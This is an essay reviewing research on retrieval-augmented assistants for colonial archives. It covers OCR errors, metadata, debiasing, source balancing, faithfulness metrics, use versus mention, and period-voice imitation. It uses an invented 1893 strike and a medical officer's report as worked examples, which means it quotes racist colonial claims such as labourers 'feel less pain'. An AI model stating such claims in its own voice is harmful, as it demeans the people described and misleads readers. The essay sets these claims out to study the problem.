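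Piryani and colleagues also cite earlier work in which retrieval began to get worse once 5% of the words were wrong. Correction could bring some newspapers below that level. If 12% of a newspaper's words were wrong, the largest reduction that Konstantinidis and colleagues achieved, 61%, would lower the figure to 4.7%.

These errors probably don't affect all writers equally. A government gazette in regular type on good paper should scan better than a workers' news-sheet from a cheap press, so it may rank higher even when both are equally relevant. In another study that Piryani and colleagues cite, a standard score for recognising personal names fell from 90% to 50% as the rate of wrong characters rose from 2% to 30%. A search for the great-grandfather's name might therefore miss a badly scanned copy of the magistrate's list.

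Metadata can help where the text is unclear or contains too little information about itself. *A Preliminary Study of RAG for Taiwanese Historical Archives* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of using metadata with 228,135 records of the Taiwan Provincial Council. History students wrote 56 questions and marked the passages that answered them. A language model then gave each reply one point for every fact correctly taken from those passages.

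Without metadata, replies averaged 0.73 points. Adding dates and similar details to each chunk before the search raised the average to 1.09, and adding the names of members, officials and agencies raised it to 1.18. Titles, abstracts and subject terms helped most, raising it to 2.14. Dates and names lowered the score when the system used them only after searching the plain text. Reordering the best 100 results by date alone reduced the average to 0.34, as a passage from the right year may still be about the wrong thing. Reordering them by names alone reduced it to 0.57.

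Lin and colleagues tested only 56 questions, and they measured whether the system found the right facts, not whose view it presented. Still, a label such as "planters' weekly, 1893" would probably help an assistant find the Clayton report when someone asks what planters thought. But the fields that worked best also carry the risk, because a catalogue title like "Coolie disturbances, 1893" would influence both which passages the assistant finds and how the model reads them.

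### Photographs and the attempt to remove bias

Image search provides some evidence on whether the embedding model adds a social bias of its own. *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* (Gavali, Sebastian and colleagues, 2026) examines a Frankfurt library's collection of more than 50,000 photographs, which the German Colonial Society and its successors gathered between 1887 and 1943. A person's name appears in 22.0% of the catalogue records labelled as European and in 3.5% of those labelled as African. Many Africans appear only under descriptions such as "2 plantation workers". A search by name will therefore mostly find the colonisers, whatever model the library uses. Windowing by date wouldn't help much either, because only 23.0% of the records have a date.

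Searching the pictures directly avoids relying on the catalogue but requires an embedding model such as CLIP, which handles both images and text. According to Gavali and colleagues, such models were trained on the modern web and return more White and male subjects than their share of the collection would justify.

Engineers can try to train this tendency out. In one method, a second model is trained to predict a person's gender or skin colour from the picture's embedding, and the main model is trained to produce embeddings that make the prediction fail. Gavali and colleagues report a 2026 test in which Awale and others used a model called DebiasCLIP to search photographs from colonial contexts. It found pictures of women less accurately than the ordinary version did. In searches for a White person, it returned no White people and over-represented Black subjects even more. The usual fairness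 tests use contemporary photographs, so a model can pass them and still fail in this way.

The embedding model can thus add a bias, and an attempt to remove it can add another. The DebiasCLIP result is only a warning for an assistant that searches documents, because text differs from photographs. Still, there is reason to expect similar trouble with text. Making a model ignore gender may be sensible when it ranks job applications, but a historian looking for indentured women needs a search that can tell them from indentured men.

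### Napoleon in three languages

A model might give much the same answer whatever passages it reads. Mahadeshwar, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Source Diversity for RAG in Historical Research*, using English, French and Dutch documents about Napoleon from several countries. The page for their conference video dates the documents to between 1805 and 1819, which covers his years in power and the start of his last exile. The researchers had three Qwen3 models answer ten questions with and without the documents, then compared the answers.

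They first used two standard measures of similarity. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and BERTScore compares the meanings of words using a language model. Both can miss a change of viewpoint. "Napoleon seized the crown in 1804" and "Napoleon accepted the crown in 1804" share five of their six words, so ROUGE-L scores them at 0.83 out of 1, although only the first presents him as a usurper.

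Frame semantics is better for detecting the difference. It classifies words by the kind of situation they evoke and the roles people play in it. "Seized" evokes a taking, perhaps with a victim, while "accepted" evokes an offer and someone who made it.

The answers about Napoleon were largely consistent by the similarity measures, but the analysis of frames showed substantial shifts in perspective. The models gave "flattened" answers without documents, differing little in outlook between languages. Adding documents made the answers more varied, in a different pattern for each language. Mahadeshwar and colleagues conclude that RAG transforms the perspective of an answer rather than neutrally adding information.

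More varied answers aren't necessarily truer. A flattened answer might be fairer to Napoleon than one that follows a pamphlet by his enemies, and comparing the frames can't show which is right. The finding matters more for how libraries test their assistants, because staff who checked only whether new answers resembled old ones could approve a change from "accepted" to "seized" without noticing it. A model will also have learned a great deal about Napoleon in training but far less about the workers at Clayton, so retrieved passages would probably have even more influence on answers about the workers.

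### Balancing the viewpoints

If the choice of passages can tilt an answer this much, a library might reserve places in its search results for opposing viewpoints, as windowing does for periods. Pellet, Perez and Puren (2026), in *ORDER*, tested something close to this on French sources from 1887: the debates of the Chamber of Deputies and two newspapers with opposed politics, *Le Gaulois* and *L'Intransigeant*. The debates were more than 30 times as large as both newspapers together. In ordinary search, they supplied 80.6% of the top three results even when the answer lay only in the newspapers, so someone comparing the two newspapers would mostly have been given passages from the debates.

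Each question had two correct documents. For questions about the newspapers alone, ordinary search found 16.6% of these documents in its top three results. Giving each of the three sources an equal number of places raised the figure to 44.4%, but a third of the places went to irrelevant speeches from the parliamentary debates. Using a classifier to decide from the question's wording whether the debates were needed raised it further, to 48.7%. For questions that needed both a newspaper and the debates, giving the sources equal places raised the figure from 48.8% to 56.1%.

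With both methods together, the share of answers that a language model judged correct rose from 31.0% to 48.1% across all questions. The classifier wrongly excluded the debates for only 2 of the 287 questions that needed them, but these mistakes are serious because later steps can't recover an excluded source.

Balance can be a remedy, at least when one large archive is crowding out the rest. Pellet and colleagues balanced sources, though, and one source can contain several viewpoints. A newspaper prints letters from people its editor disagrees with, and the official files Guha read included statements by the rebels. Balancing viewpoints would mean labelling each passage, and in a large archive a language model would probably have to do it. In *LLMs as annotators*, Zhao, Siro and Hollink (2026) found that models asked to spot contentious language in historical material flagged colonial and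 identity terms too readily and missed words whose meaning had shifted. A model sorting passages about Clayton might label a shipping list hostile because it contains "coolies", but fail to flag "when unwatched".

Balancing perspectives also works only for people who left records. If a library gave equal space to the planters' newspaper and the governor's dispatches, its assistant would present two sides of the strike but leave out the strikers' own account. That could mislead readers more than an answer based on the newspaper alone, because an answer with two sides looks complete.

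The assistant may also wrongly treat sources as equally credible because they have equal places in the retrieved results. It should read both the newspaper and the magistrate's file if it can, but it shouldn't report that the workers left either because they were idle or because they hadn't been paid, as if the evidence for each were equally strong.

Archibot can also pass only eight passages to its model. Including two viewpoints from each of six periods would take twelve, even before considering the passages' quality. A library would therefore have to choose what to balance based on the question. If someone asks how the colonial press described the strike, it makes sense to give rival papers equal space. But if someone asks how many people walked out, one good list is more useful than many editorials, and reserving places for editorials makes the assistant less likely to find the list.

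## Why faithfulness to a source is different from truth

Even when the search gives the model the right passages, library staff will want to check its answers. The usual check is whether each answer follows from its passages. That makes sense for most uses of RAG, but when a source is prejudiced, an answer can pass the check by repeating the prejudice.

### Faithfulness, factual accuracy and attribution

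Faithfulness is how well the retrieved passages support an answer's claims, while factual accuracy is how far those claims are true. "About forty labourers left Clayton" is faithful to the planters' newspaper but inaccurate, since 212 left. If the assistant has only the newspaper, it would be unfaithful to answer that "the manager had withheld their wages", even though this is accurate. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) warns that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect passage.

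A claim normally counts as supported if it can be inferred from the source. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks a model's reasoning step by step, counts a step as faithful if the references support it directly or if it follows logically from them alone. "Fewer than a hundred labourers left" would therefore also be faithful to the newspaper, but it would be just as wrong.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) defines attribution as the accurate use of source documents to support generated text. Its standard is called "Attributable to Identified Sources". When a system produces a sentence, s, and cites P, some part of a collection, the sentence meets the standard if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s".

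The judges first read the answer without the source, so that they can't use the source to make sense of vague wording. They work out the answer's full meaning from the conversation, so "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Then they see the source and reject the answer if any part of it goes beyond the source or misrepresents it by omitting important context.

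The definition also specifies when the judge reads the sentence, which is useful for archives. If an editor wrote in 1893 that wages "are now higher than ever", an assistant that repeats this today in the present tense fails the test, because the editor made no claim about today.

But the test doesn't require the answer to include the words "according to". If an assistant writes "The workers were an idle race" and links to the planters' newspaper, the judge asks whether the workers were an idle race according to the newspaper. The newspaper did print that claim, so the sentence passes. The sentence is voicing because it lacks the words "according to", but the judge adds them when applying the test.

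Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that they avoid judging whether a statement is true. They treat the source as a reference and leave its quality to other measures. They suggest that a real system may select its sources for trustworthiness, but an archive keeps untrustworthy documents on purpose.

### The usual score

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, turned faithfulness into a number that software can calculate. A language model splits an answer into short statements, then decides whether the retrieved passages support each one. The score is the share that they support:

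F = |V| / |S|

Here |S| is the number of statements in the answer and |V| is the number of supported ones.

To test the score, Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT answered a question about each page twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it, and human annotators chose the more faithful answer. The Ragas score matched their choice 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT rated each answer from 0 to 10. This is good evidence that the score measures faithfulness, but we can learn little about archives from it, because a faithful summary of a recent Wikipedia page will usually also be true.

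The faithfulness score is still in use. *ragR* (2026), a toolkit for the programming language R, includes it, and so does *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Robust Multilingual Document Question Answering*, whose pipeline is meant for historical newspapers. That pipeline should choose the most probable answer whose score is at least some threshold, τ. The prompt also forbids outside knowledge.

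The researchers tried the pipeline on Wikipedia passages rather than newspapers. An answer about the consequences of the First World War scored 0.357, which is what 5 supported claims out of 14 would give. They attribute the score to material the model added from its training. The answer listed the break-up of Austria-Hungary, a real consequence of the war, but also the outbreak of both world wars, though the first cannot be a consequence of itself. The score does not distinguish between true and false claims of this kind. The system also scored 0 when it rightly declined to explain how the Romans' interstellar travels had influenced Egyptian temples.

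### Three answers about pain

In an invented example, a colonial medical officer writes in a report from the 1890s that the indentured labourers feel less pain than Europeans and need no chloroform for minor operations. A reader asks how the estate hospital treated its patients, and the assistant retrieves only this report.

A voiced answer would be: "The labourers felt less pain than Europeans. They did not need chloroform for minor operations."

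A flagged answer would read, "The medical officer claimed that the labourers felt less pain than Europeans and that they did not need chloroform for minor operations."

A corrected answer could repeat the flagged one and add: "In fact, the labourers felt pain just as Europeans did."

| Answer | Claims | Supported by the report | Faithfulness | True | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
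| Flagged | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Flagged and corrected | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 1 |

The voiced answer scores as high on faithfulness as the flagged one, and the corrected answer scores lowest. A library that set its faithfulness threshold at 0.8 would publish the officer's prejudice as fact and block the answer that contradicts it.

Checking factual accuracy catches the voiced answer, but it can't replace checking faithfulness. Someone would have to know whether each claim is true, and for most events in an archive nobody does. Without the magistrate's file, for example, nobody could mark "some forty" as wrong. An answer could also score 1 for accuracy while ignoring the collection. "The labourers felt pain just as Europeans did" is true, but a reader wouldn't learn from it how the hospital treated them.

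The faithfulness score penalises only some kinds of correction. If the assistant left out the claim about pain and reported only the officer's view of chloroform, it would score 1 out of 1. Openly contradicting the claim lowers the score, unless the search also returns a modern history of medicine that supports the contradiction. The corrected answer would then score 3 out of 3. A library can therefore make some corrections count as "faithful" by adding reliable modern works to its collection.

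### Could a better metric tell them apart?

A defender of automatic scoring could reply that this is a fault in one formula, which researchers can fix. Researchers do revise such tests. For example, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs two passages for the same question, only one of which is sufficient to answer it, and checks that the model answers from that passage and declines to answer from the other.

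A similar change to the scorer could deal with voicing. It would treat "the labourers felt less pain" and "the medical officer wrote that the labourers felt less pain" as different claims, and count the officer's report as evidence only for the second. The voiced answer would then score 0 out of 2 and the flagged answer 2 out of 2. A separate check against trusted reference works could verify the correction.

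This would be an improvement, and any library that tests an archival assistant should try it, but someone has to decide which claims need attribution. If all of them do, the assistant must write "the newspaper reported that" before every steamer's arrival and sugar price, and readers will probably stop noticing the phrase before they reach a claim where it matters. If only doubtful claims need it, someone has to identify them, which takes the kind of historical judgement that an automatic score was supposed to replace.

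The attribution might also disappear before scoring begins. Ragas prompts a model to make one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. A model could easily extract "The labourers felt less pain" from "The medical officer claimed that the labourers felt less pain". The flagged and voiced answers would then be identical when the scorer compared them with the report.

An answer can name its source and still endorse the claim. "The medical officer noted that the labourers felt less pain" names the source, but "noted" implies that the officer was right. A scorer that checked only for a named source would pass this sentence. Frame analysis, which revealed the shifts of perspective in the answers about Napoleon, might detect the difference between "noted" and "claimed".

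Human experts can judge directly whether a model distinguishes a belief from a technical fact. In *Évaluation des architectures RAG pour la synthèse orientée requête*, Gautheron (2026) built a RAG system on 733 articles from *Le Médiéviste et l'Ordinateur*, a French journal about computing in medieval history that ran from 1979 to 2003. Gautheron also drew up a scoring grid for experts, with questions marked from 0 to 3, and one part of it covers this distinction.

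The prompt already told the model to report the writers' hopes as beliefs of their time. In the one answer that Gautheron analysed in detail with a historian, the model did describe an outlook, "militant and optimistic" from the first years, but attributed it to the wrong people. It had generalised from the founders' 1979 editorial, while that year's research articles described breakdowns, punched cards and serious doubts. It also used a 1993 quotation to illustrate what the pioneers felt in 1979. An amended score would therefore have to check who held a belief and when, as well as whether the answer presents it as a belief.

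### Using words and mentioning them

The amended score relies on philosophers' distinction between using a word and mentioning it, which Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. Someone who says that bananas have a peel is using the word "bananas", while someone who says that "bananas" has seven letters, or that Dan said "bananas", is mentioning it. An assistant that voices a source uses the source's language, as the Clayton editor used the word "coolies". An assistant that flags the language mentions it, as a historian does when writing that the editor called the workers "coolies".

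Gligorić and colleagues tested whether models could tell use from mention in online arguments. They paired hateful or false statements with replies that repeated some of their words to reject them, such as a reply saying it was inaccurate to call a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy". GPT-4, the best of the three models they tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation.

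Confusing use with mention also affected GPT-4's later judgements. When asked to judge the replies themselves, it wrongly classified 15.8% of those on which it had made this mistake as hateful or misinformation, compared with 4.5% of the others. Teaching the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. A library that used a similar detector to block offensive answers from its assistant could also block answers that quote offensive language and flag it, because they contain the same words.

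Those models are old, and newer ones probably do better. But *Speaking of Language* (2026), a discussion of research on language about language, still includes the question among the field's research directions.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) report a related confusion in newer models. They gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", using 500 true statements and 500 false ones. The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. On average, the models were 28 percentage points less accurate when X was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and reversed with "I seriously doubt", with the models 14 points more accurate on false statements.

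The models' written reasoning helps explain this. In 43% of sampled responses, the model checked whether X was true instead of whether the user believed it. When X was false, these responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Telling the models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81% for "believe" and three similar phrasings, so the models could identify what the user believed but often judged whether it was true instead.

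A scoring model could make the same mistake about the pain report. If asked whether the officer wrote that the labourers felt less pain, it might answer no because they didn't feel less pain, and so mark down a correct, flagged answer. Nguyen and Salim tested models on users' own beliefs rather than on documents and left out the leading closed models, so the error rate in an archive could be quite different.

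Their remedy, telling the assistant not to fact-check, will make it report the officer's belief more reliably, but Nguyen and Salim warn that the instruction could also suppress legitimate corrections. The library could reduce this risk by giving the instruction only to the model that scores the answers, not to the one that writes them.

### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

A current model has almost certainly learned in training that no racial or ethnic group is insensitive to pain. Whether this affects its answer depends on how it handles passages that contradict what it has learned.

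In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether models follow a document that conflicts with their own answer, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They altered the answer in each supporting document, sometimes slightly and sometimes wildly. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both followed it about 90% of the time.

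The models resisted large errors better than small ones. In one example, a drug's maximum daily dose was 30 mg. GPT-4o accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but when the document gave 300 mg, it returned to its answer from memory, 20 mg. An archive's errors may well be plausible ones, like the figure of "some forty" strikers, which a model would have no obvious reason to reject.

*FaithEval*, a benchmark from the same year, treats the opposite behaviour as correct. Some of its nearly 5,000 problems include a passage that contradicts common knowledge, such as the claim that wood is magnetic. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing model safety, a model passes if it sticks strictly to the false premise. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that models often failed because they answered from common knowledge instead.

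So a model that rejects a false document scores well on ClashEval and badly on FaithEval. FaithEval's standard suits a question about what the planters thought, while ClashEval's suits one about why the workers left.

### Newer models and the effect of instructions

Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that many contradictory findings about whether models follow the text they are given or keep to what they learned in training come from different test conditions. He asked five models 450 questions, mostly on facts such as who directed a film, and gave them a sentence with a wrong answer to each. When the sentence came just before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it 98% of the time. When the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the rates for Claude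 and GPT-5.5 fell to 85% and 84%. In that condition, Claude followed 95% of the false sentences about obscure subjects but 72% of those about famous ones.

Instructions had a much larger effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to answer only from the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

| Model | Followed the false sentence when told to use only the document | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
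|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 71% |

These figures include many questions for which the models had no correct answer to give up. Without any document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the 450 questions correctly, and Claude 52%. Accepting a plausible sentence about an obscure film is quite reasonable.

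The effect of the instructions should still worry libraries. Telling an archival assistant to "use only the documents" is an obvious way to discourage invention, but in this experiment it also removed all resistance to false documents. A library's warning about its sources may also have less effect on an openly available model than on a leading commercial one.

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a period prejudice. They asked 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, and supplied the most popular misconception for each one as the retrieved passage. With an ordinary RAG prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 15% correctly. This was deliberately a worst case, with one misleading passage and nothing to contradict it, but an assistant with only the medical officer's report would be in much the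 same position.

Accuracy rose to 62% when the prompt had the model give the answer implied by the passage, give its own answer, compare them, identify the premise behind any conflict, and then choose between the two answers.

In a separate test with 2,250 questions, each paired with a sound passage and an altered one, the same steps raised accuracy on altered passages from 63% to 78% but lowered it on sound ones from 85% to 67%. At those rates, using the steps for every question would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the passages were wrong. Few libraries have a collection that bad, so it would make more sense to use the steps only when there is some reason to suspect a passage.

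That choice is hard to automate. Chen and colleagues had a model estimate how badly each passage conflicted with the expected answer, then sent the worst 30% through the five steps. Accuracy on altered passages was 68.5%, about one point above what would be expected from choosing 30% at random. A plain instruction to use the passage unless it conflicts with established facts reached 73.5%, achieving roughly 70% of the full procedure's gain. The instruction is probably the better starting point for a small library, although Chen and colleagues give no figure for its effect on sound passages.

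Readers might also want to see why an assistant overruled a document, but the steps it displays may not show the real reason. When the researchers added a statement to the reasoning that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the passage, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78% to 28%. The same statement barely affected three Claude models, even though the five steps had improved their answers too. Their written reasoning may therefore have had little influence on their answers.

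A model can also rely too heavily on its training. *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026) cites studies in which large models disregarded retrieved evidence that contradicted their training. In an archive, that could make a discovery useless. If every published history had blamed agitators for the Clayton strike, the magistrate's list of unpaid wages would conflict with the model's training, and the model should follow the list.

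A historical dispute is also quite different from a question about who directed a film. *From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) found that added passages changed models' answers more easily on stable facts than on changing or disputed ones. Models almost always followed the document in Jeripity Venkata's test, but that result may therefore overstate how readily a model would adopt a document's position in a historical controversy.

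### Who wrote the passage, and when

A historian would trust the magistrate's list more than the planters' newspaper on wages, and would trust neither on the biology of pain. These experiments mostly test the narrower ability to notice that a claim is implausible. Wu and colleagues changed the answer inside a document without changing the document's source. Jeripity Venkata's false sentences had no author or date.

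His instruction that a document "may contain errors" shows that models can act on a warning about credibility, but not that they would infer one from a label such as "planters' weekly, 1893". The instruction also didn't specify what the document might be wrong about, whereas the planters' newspaper could be reliable on sugar prices and worthless on the workers' character.

Models might also be swayed by confident wording. Jeripity Venkata cites controlled experiments in which models followed assertive passages more often, and a study of real documents that found almost no relationship. If the effect exists in archives, it would favor prejudiced writers, because people seldom hedge a view they take for granted.

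Models can make some use of dates. Jeripity Venkata examined 60 cases in which Llama had rejected the false sentence, and a minority involved impossible chronology, such as naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Noticing that a king died too early to be someone's father is much easier than discounting a medical opinion because a colonial doctor wrote it in the 1890s. Models can also miss a date that matters, as Gautheron's system did when it used a quotation from 1993 for 1979.

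A library could test whether provenance affects the assistant's answers by giving it the same sentence about pain labelled as from an estate doctor's report of 1894, labelled as from a medical textbook of 2024, and with no label. If the assistant stated the claim as fact equally often in each case, the labels would be having no effect.

### Can a document make a safe model say something harmful?

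A current assistant would almost certainly say no if asked, without any documents, whether some peoples feel less pain than others. If its prompt contains the medical report and an instruction to use nothing else, following that instruction means ignoring the knowledge behind that answer. The results on misconceptions give some reason to expect that the assistant will sometimes repeat the report's claim.

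How often this happens is much less certain. Developers train models specifically to avoid demeaning people, so a model might resist the medical officer's claim far more firmly than it resists a wrong drug dose or film director. That protection could be weaker when the prejudice is politely worded. If a doctor wrote of the labourers' "diminished sensibility", the sentence would contain none of the usual words of hateful text and would look like a medical finding.

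Staff couldn't detect the problem from the faithfulness score, since the answer about pain that the assistant gave in its own voice scored 1. To measure it, they could ask each question with and without the retrieved passages and count the demeaning statements the assistant makes in its own voice, excluding those it only attributes to a source. An automatic detector that confuses use with mention, as GPT-4 often did, would count the attributed statements too, and the library might mistake its most careful answers for its most harmful.

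## Answering in the source's own voice

Some institutions want software to speak as people from the past, and historians have long argued for understanding those people on their own terms. But a library would not want its assistant to state that labourers feel less pain than Europeans. Whether the historians' argument justifies answering in a source's voice depends partly on how much of the source the assistant adopts.

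### From quotation to character

An assistant can borrow the Clayton editor's words, his claims, his vocabulary or his whole identity:

| What it borrows | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| His words, in quotation | The planters' weekly called the workers "an idle race when unwatched." |
| His claims, in close paraphrase | The workers were lazy without supervision and left because agitators told them to. |
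| His vocabulary | About forty coolies deserted the Clayton estate on a Tuesday in 1893. |
| His identity, in character | "Some forty of our coolies quitted Clayton on Tuesday. What would you expect of an idle race?" |

Only the quotation attributes the claim to the editor. It is a minimal form of flagging, since it names the newspaper but gives the reader no other reason to doubt the claim. The close paraphrase restates the editor's claims in modern English without attributing them to him. A model told to be brief could easily write it, because "according to the planters' weekly" looks unnecessary.

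The answer in the editor's vocabulary never calls anyone lazy, but it does use the word "deserted". Under colonial labour law, indentured workers who left an estate committed the offence of desertion, so the word makes the walkout a breach of duty, much as "insurgents" did for the peasants in Guha's files.

When an assistant speaks in an agreed role, AI developers usually treat its lines as performance rather than sincere assertion. Readers know the assistant is playing an editor, but they can't tell which sentences the editor printed and which the assistant made up.

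### The Sarawak Gazette chatbot

Borrowed vocabulary is probably the hardest of these to notice. For *Measuring the Feasibility of a Question and Answering System*, Yusuf and Saee (2025) built a RAG chatbot on 249 issues of the *Sarawak Gazette* from 1907 to 1958. The *Gazette*, founded in 1870, was the government paper of the Brookes, a family of English rajahs who ruled Sarawak, on Borneo, until 1946. Britain then ruled Sarawak as a colony until 1963.

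To test it, they had a language model write 100 questions and reference answers from random passages. Ten people with a background in Sarawak's history rated these for accuracy and clarity, and the average was 2.9 out of 3. The chatbot then answered the questions, and software compared the words in its answers with those in the reference answers:

precision = distinct words in both answers / distinct words in the chatbot's answer

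recall = distinct words in both answers / distinct words in the reference answer

The chatbot averaged 0.487 for precision and 0.430 for recall. Another score compared the two answers' embeddings. None of these measures accounts for the gazette's colonial viewpoint, and Yusuf and Saee don't discuss it.

Counting shared words can even give an assistant a higher score for keeping that viewpoint. If the reference answer were "native entertainments", an assistant that wrote exactly that would score 1 for both recall and precision. "Malay entertainments" would score 0.5 for both. "What the gazette called native entertainments" would score 1 for recall but only 0.33 for precision, because four of its six words are not in the reference answer.

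In a real answer about the sections of the Malaya Borneo Exhibition, the chatbot listed "native entertainments such as Hathorn and Borsa performances". "Native" isn't necessarily an insult, and Malaysia's constitution still uses it for the indigenous peoples of Sarawak. But the answer kept the colonial category and probably got the name of a performance wrong. "Borsa" seems to be a misreading of *boria*, a kind of musical theatre from Penang.

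Yusuf and Saee think the reference answers may have scored well because the model wrote them in modern words, which are easier to understand than the gazette's. Modern wording helps most readers, but it can also hide an old outlook, as in the tidied summary of Casement's order.

### The case for using the past's own terms

The case for voicing begins with the idea that people in the past had reasons for what they did, and that historians have to work out how those reasons looked to them. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued in *The Idea of History* (1946) that history is the re-enactment of past thought. One of his examples was a Roman emperor's edict. To understand it, historians have to not only translate it but also see the problem as the emperor saw it, consider what else he could have done, and find his reasons for choosing as he did. By this standard, "the editor was prejudiced"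 explains little about the Clayton report, because it doesn't tell us what he thought an estate needed or why he thought agitators were a sufficient explanation.

If that is right, describing past thought in today's terms can make it unrecognisable. Historians call judging or describing the past by present-day standards and concepts presentism. Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, argued in "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas" (1969) that an account of what people meant can't be right if they could never have been brought to accept it. In a later essay he discussed peasants who believed in witches. A historian who starts from the fact that the belief was false will look for something wrong with the peasants, such as mass delirium, and may never ask whether they had good reasons given everything else they believed.

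Prejudices need the same treatment, because historians want to explain them too. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) make this argument in *TIMECAPSULE* about a language model they trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875, most of them British. They say that training such a model to avoid demeaning statements, as ordinary chat models are trained to do, might make it safer to talk to, but it would falsify the record, and scholars could no longer use the model to study Victorian ideas about race and empire.

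Their evidence includes a map of fifty words, arranged by how the model represents them. In TimeCapsule, "progress" is close to "dominion", "conquest" and "empire". In BERT, an older model trained on modern text, it is close to "improvement", "invention" and "machine". This is suggestive, but the mapping technique can distort distances, and the models differ in design as well as training text.

This argument shows that readers need the source's terms, not that an assistant should talk about 1893 as people did in 1893, prejudices included. Readers can get those terms from a quotation, which also shows whose terms they are. Collingwood likewise thought that historians re-enact a thought in the context of their own knowledge, and so criticise it and correct its errors.

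Skinner's rule also applies to the people a source describes. The Clayton workers would hardly have accepted that they left "at the bidding of agitators". So an assistant that answers in the editor's voice out of respect for his terms disregards how the workers understood their own actions.

TimeCapsule also differs from an archival assistant because scholars study the model itself, so training away its prejudices destroys the evidence they came for. With an archival assistant, the planters' newspaper stays on the library's server whatever the assistant writes. A softened answer can still hide the editor's words from readers who never open the scan, which is a reason to quote him without agreeing with him. Grigorian and Yaghoobian want historically faithful models to be specialised tools for scholarly and creative work, and don't recommend their wide use as conversational agents.

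### Can a model speak for the past?

Answering in a period's voice also requires a model that can imitate that voice accurately. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A second model, trained to date prose, most often placed the continuations in the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples of period prose instead of one didn't help.

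Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, worked better. A fine-tuned version of the smaller GPT-4o mini produced prose that the dating model could barely distinguish from real prose of the period. Human readers were better at telling the two apart. Underwood and colleagues showed experts four answers to the same question and asked which came from a real book of the period. The experts were right 56% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They picked the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time and GPT-4o's 10%.

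The researchers chose subjects that people now understand differently, including places outside Europe, which writers of the time often described in racial generalisations. They had first asked readers to judge whether single answers were plausible for 1914. Even readers with doctorates found this difficult, partly because it raised the question "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" A library checking whether an assistant's period voice is plausible would have to answer that question too.

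Newer models are much better at writing in a period voice. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Some asked for a passage that a particular kind of writer might have written at a particular date. On these writing tasks, real period answers averaged 90, while GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-4.1 44, GPT-5.6 72 and GPT-6 Astra 71. GPT-6 Astra's style usually matched the requested date to within four years.

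These models' imitations are still detectable because they exaggerate whatever differs most from present-day manners. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women become excessively pious. A model playing the Clayton editor might therefore make him cruder than he was. That would mislead readers about the planters and might also make them think prejudice is always easy to recognise.

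Training models only on old text keeps out modern attitudes but hasn't yet made them better at speaking in a period voice. Talkie-1930, a model trained on text written before 1930, was the best of seven openly available models at judging which passages were probable for their period, but it scored only 33 when it had to write its own. TimeCapsule's ignorance of later events can also produce answers that are hard to interpret. Given the word "computer", it described an enlarged lung full of pus. Grigorian and Yaghoobian link calculation to disease through mortality statistics, and regard the answer as a clue to how Victorians connected these ideas. It might just as well be a random association, since medical works make up 7% of the training documents.

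These experiments don't settle how well an archival assistant would imitate its sources. The models had no retrieved documents to draw on, and such documents might have made their imitations more accurate. *Chronologic* also left out Claude models because it used them as judges.

### Whose claim and whose voice

Even a perfect imitation would leave readers unsure who is making the claim. As with the Clayton report, an unmarked claim would sound like the library's own. Answering in character makes the problem less obvious, because readers know that somebody is performing but not which parts come from the documents.

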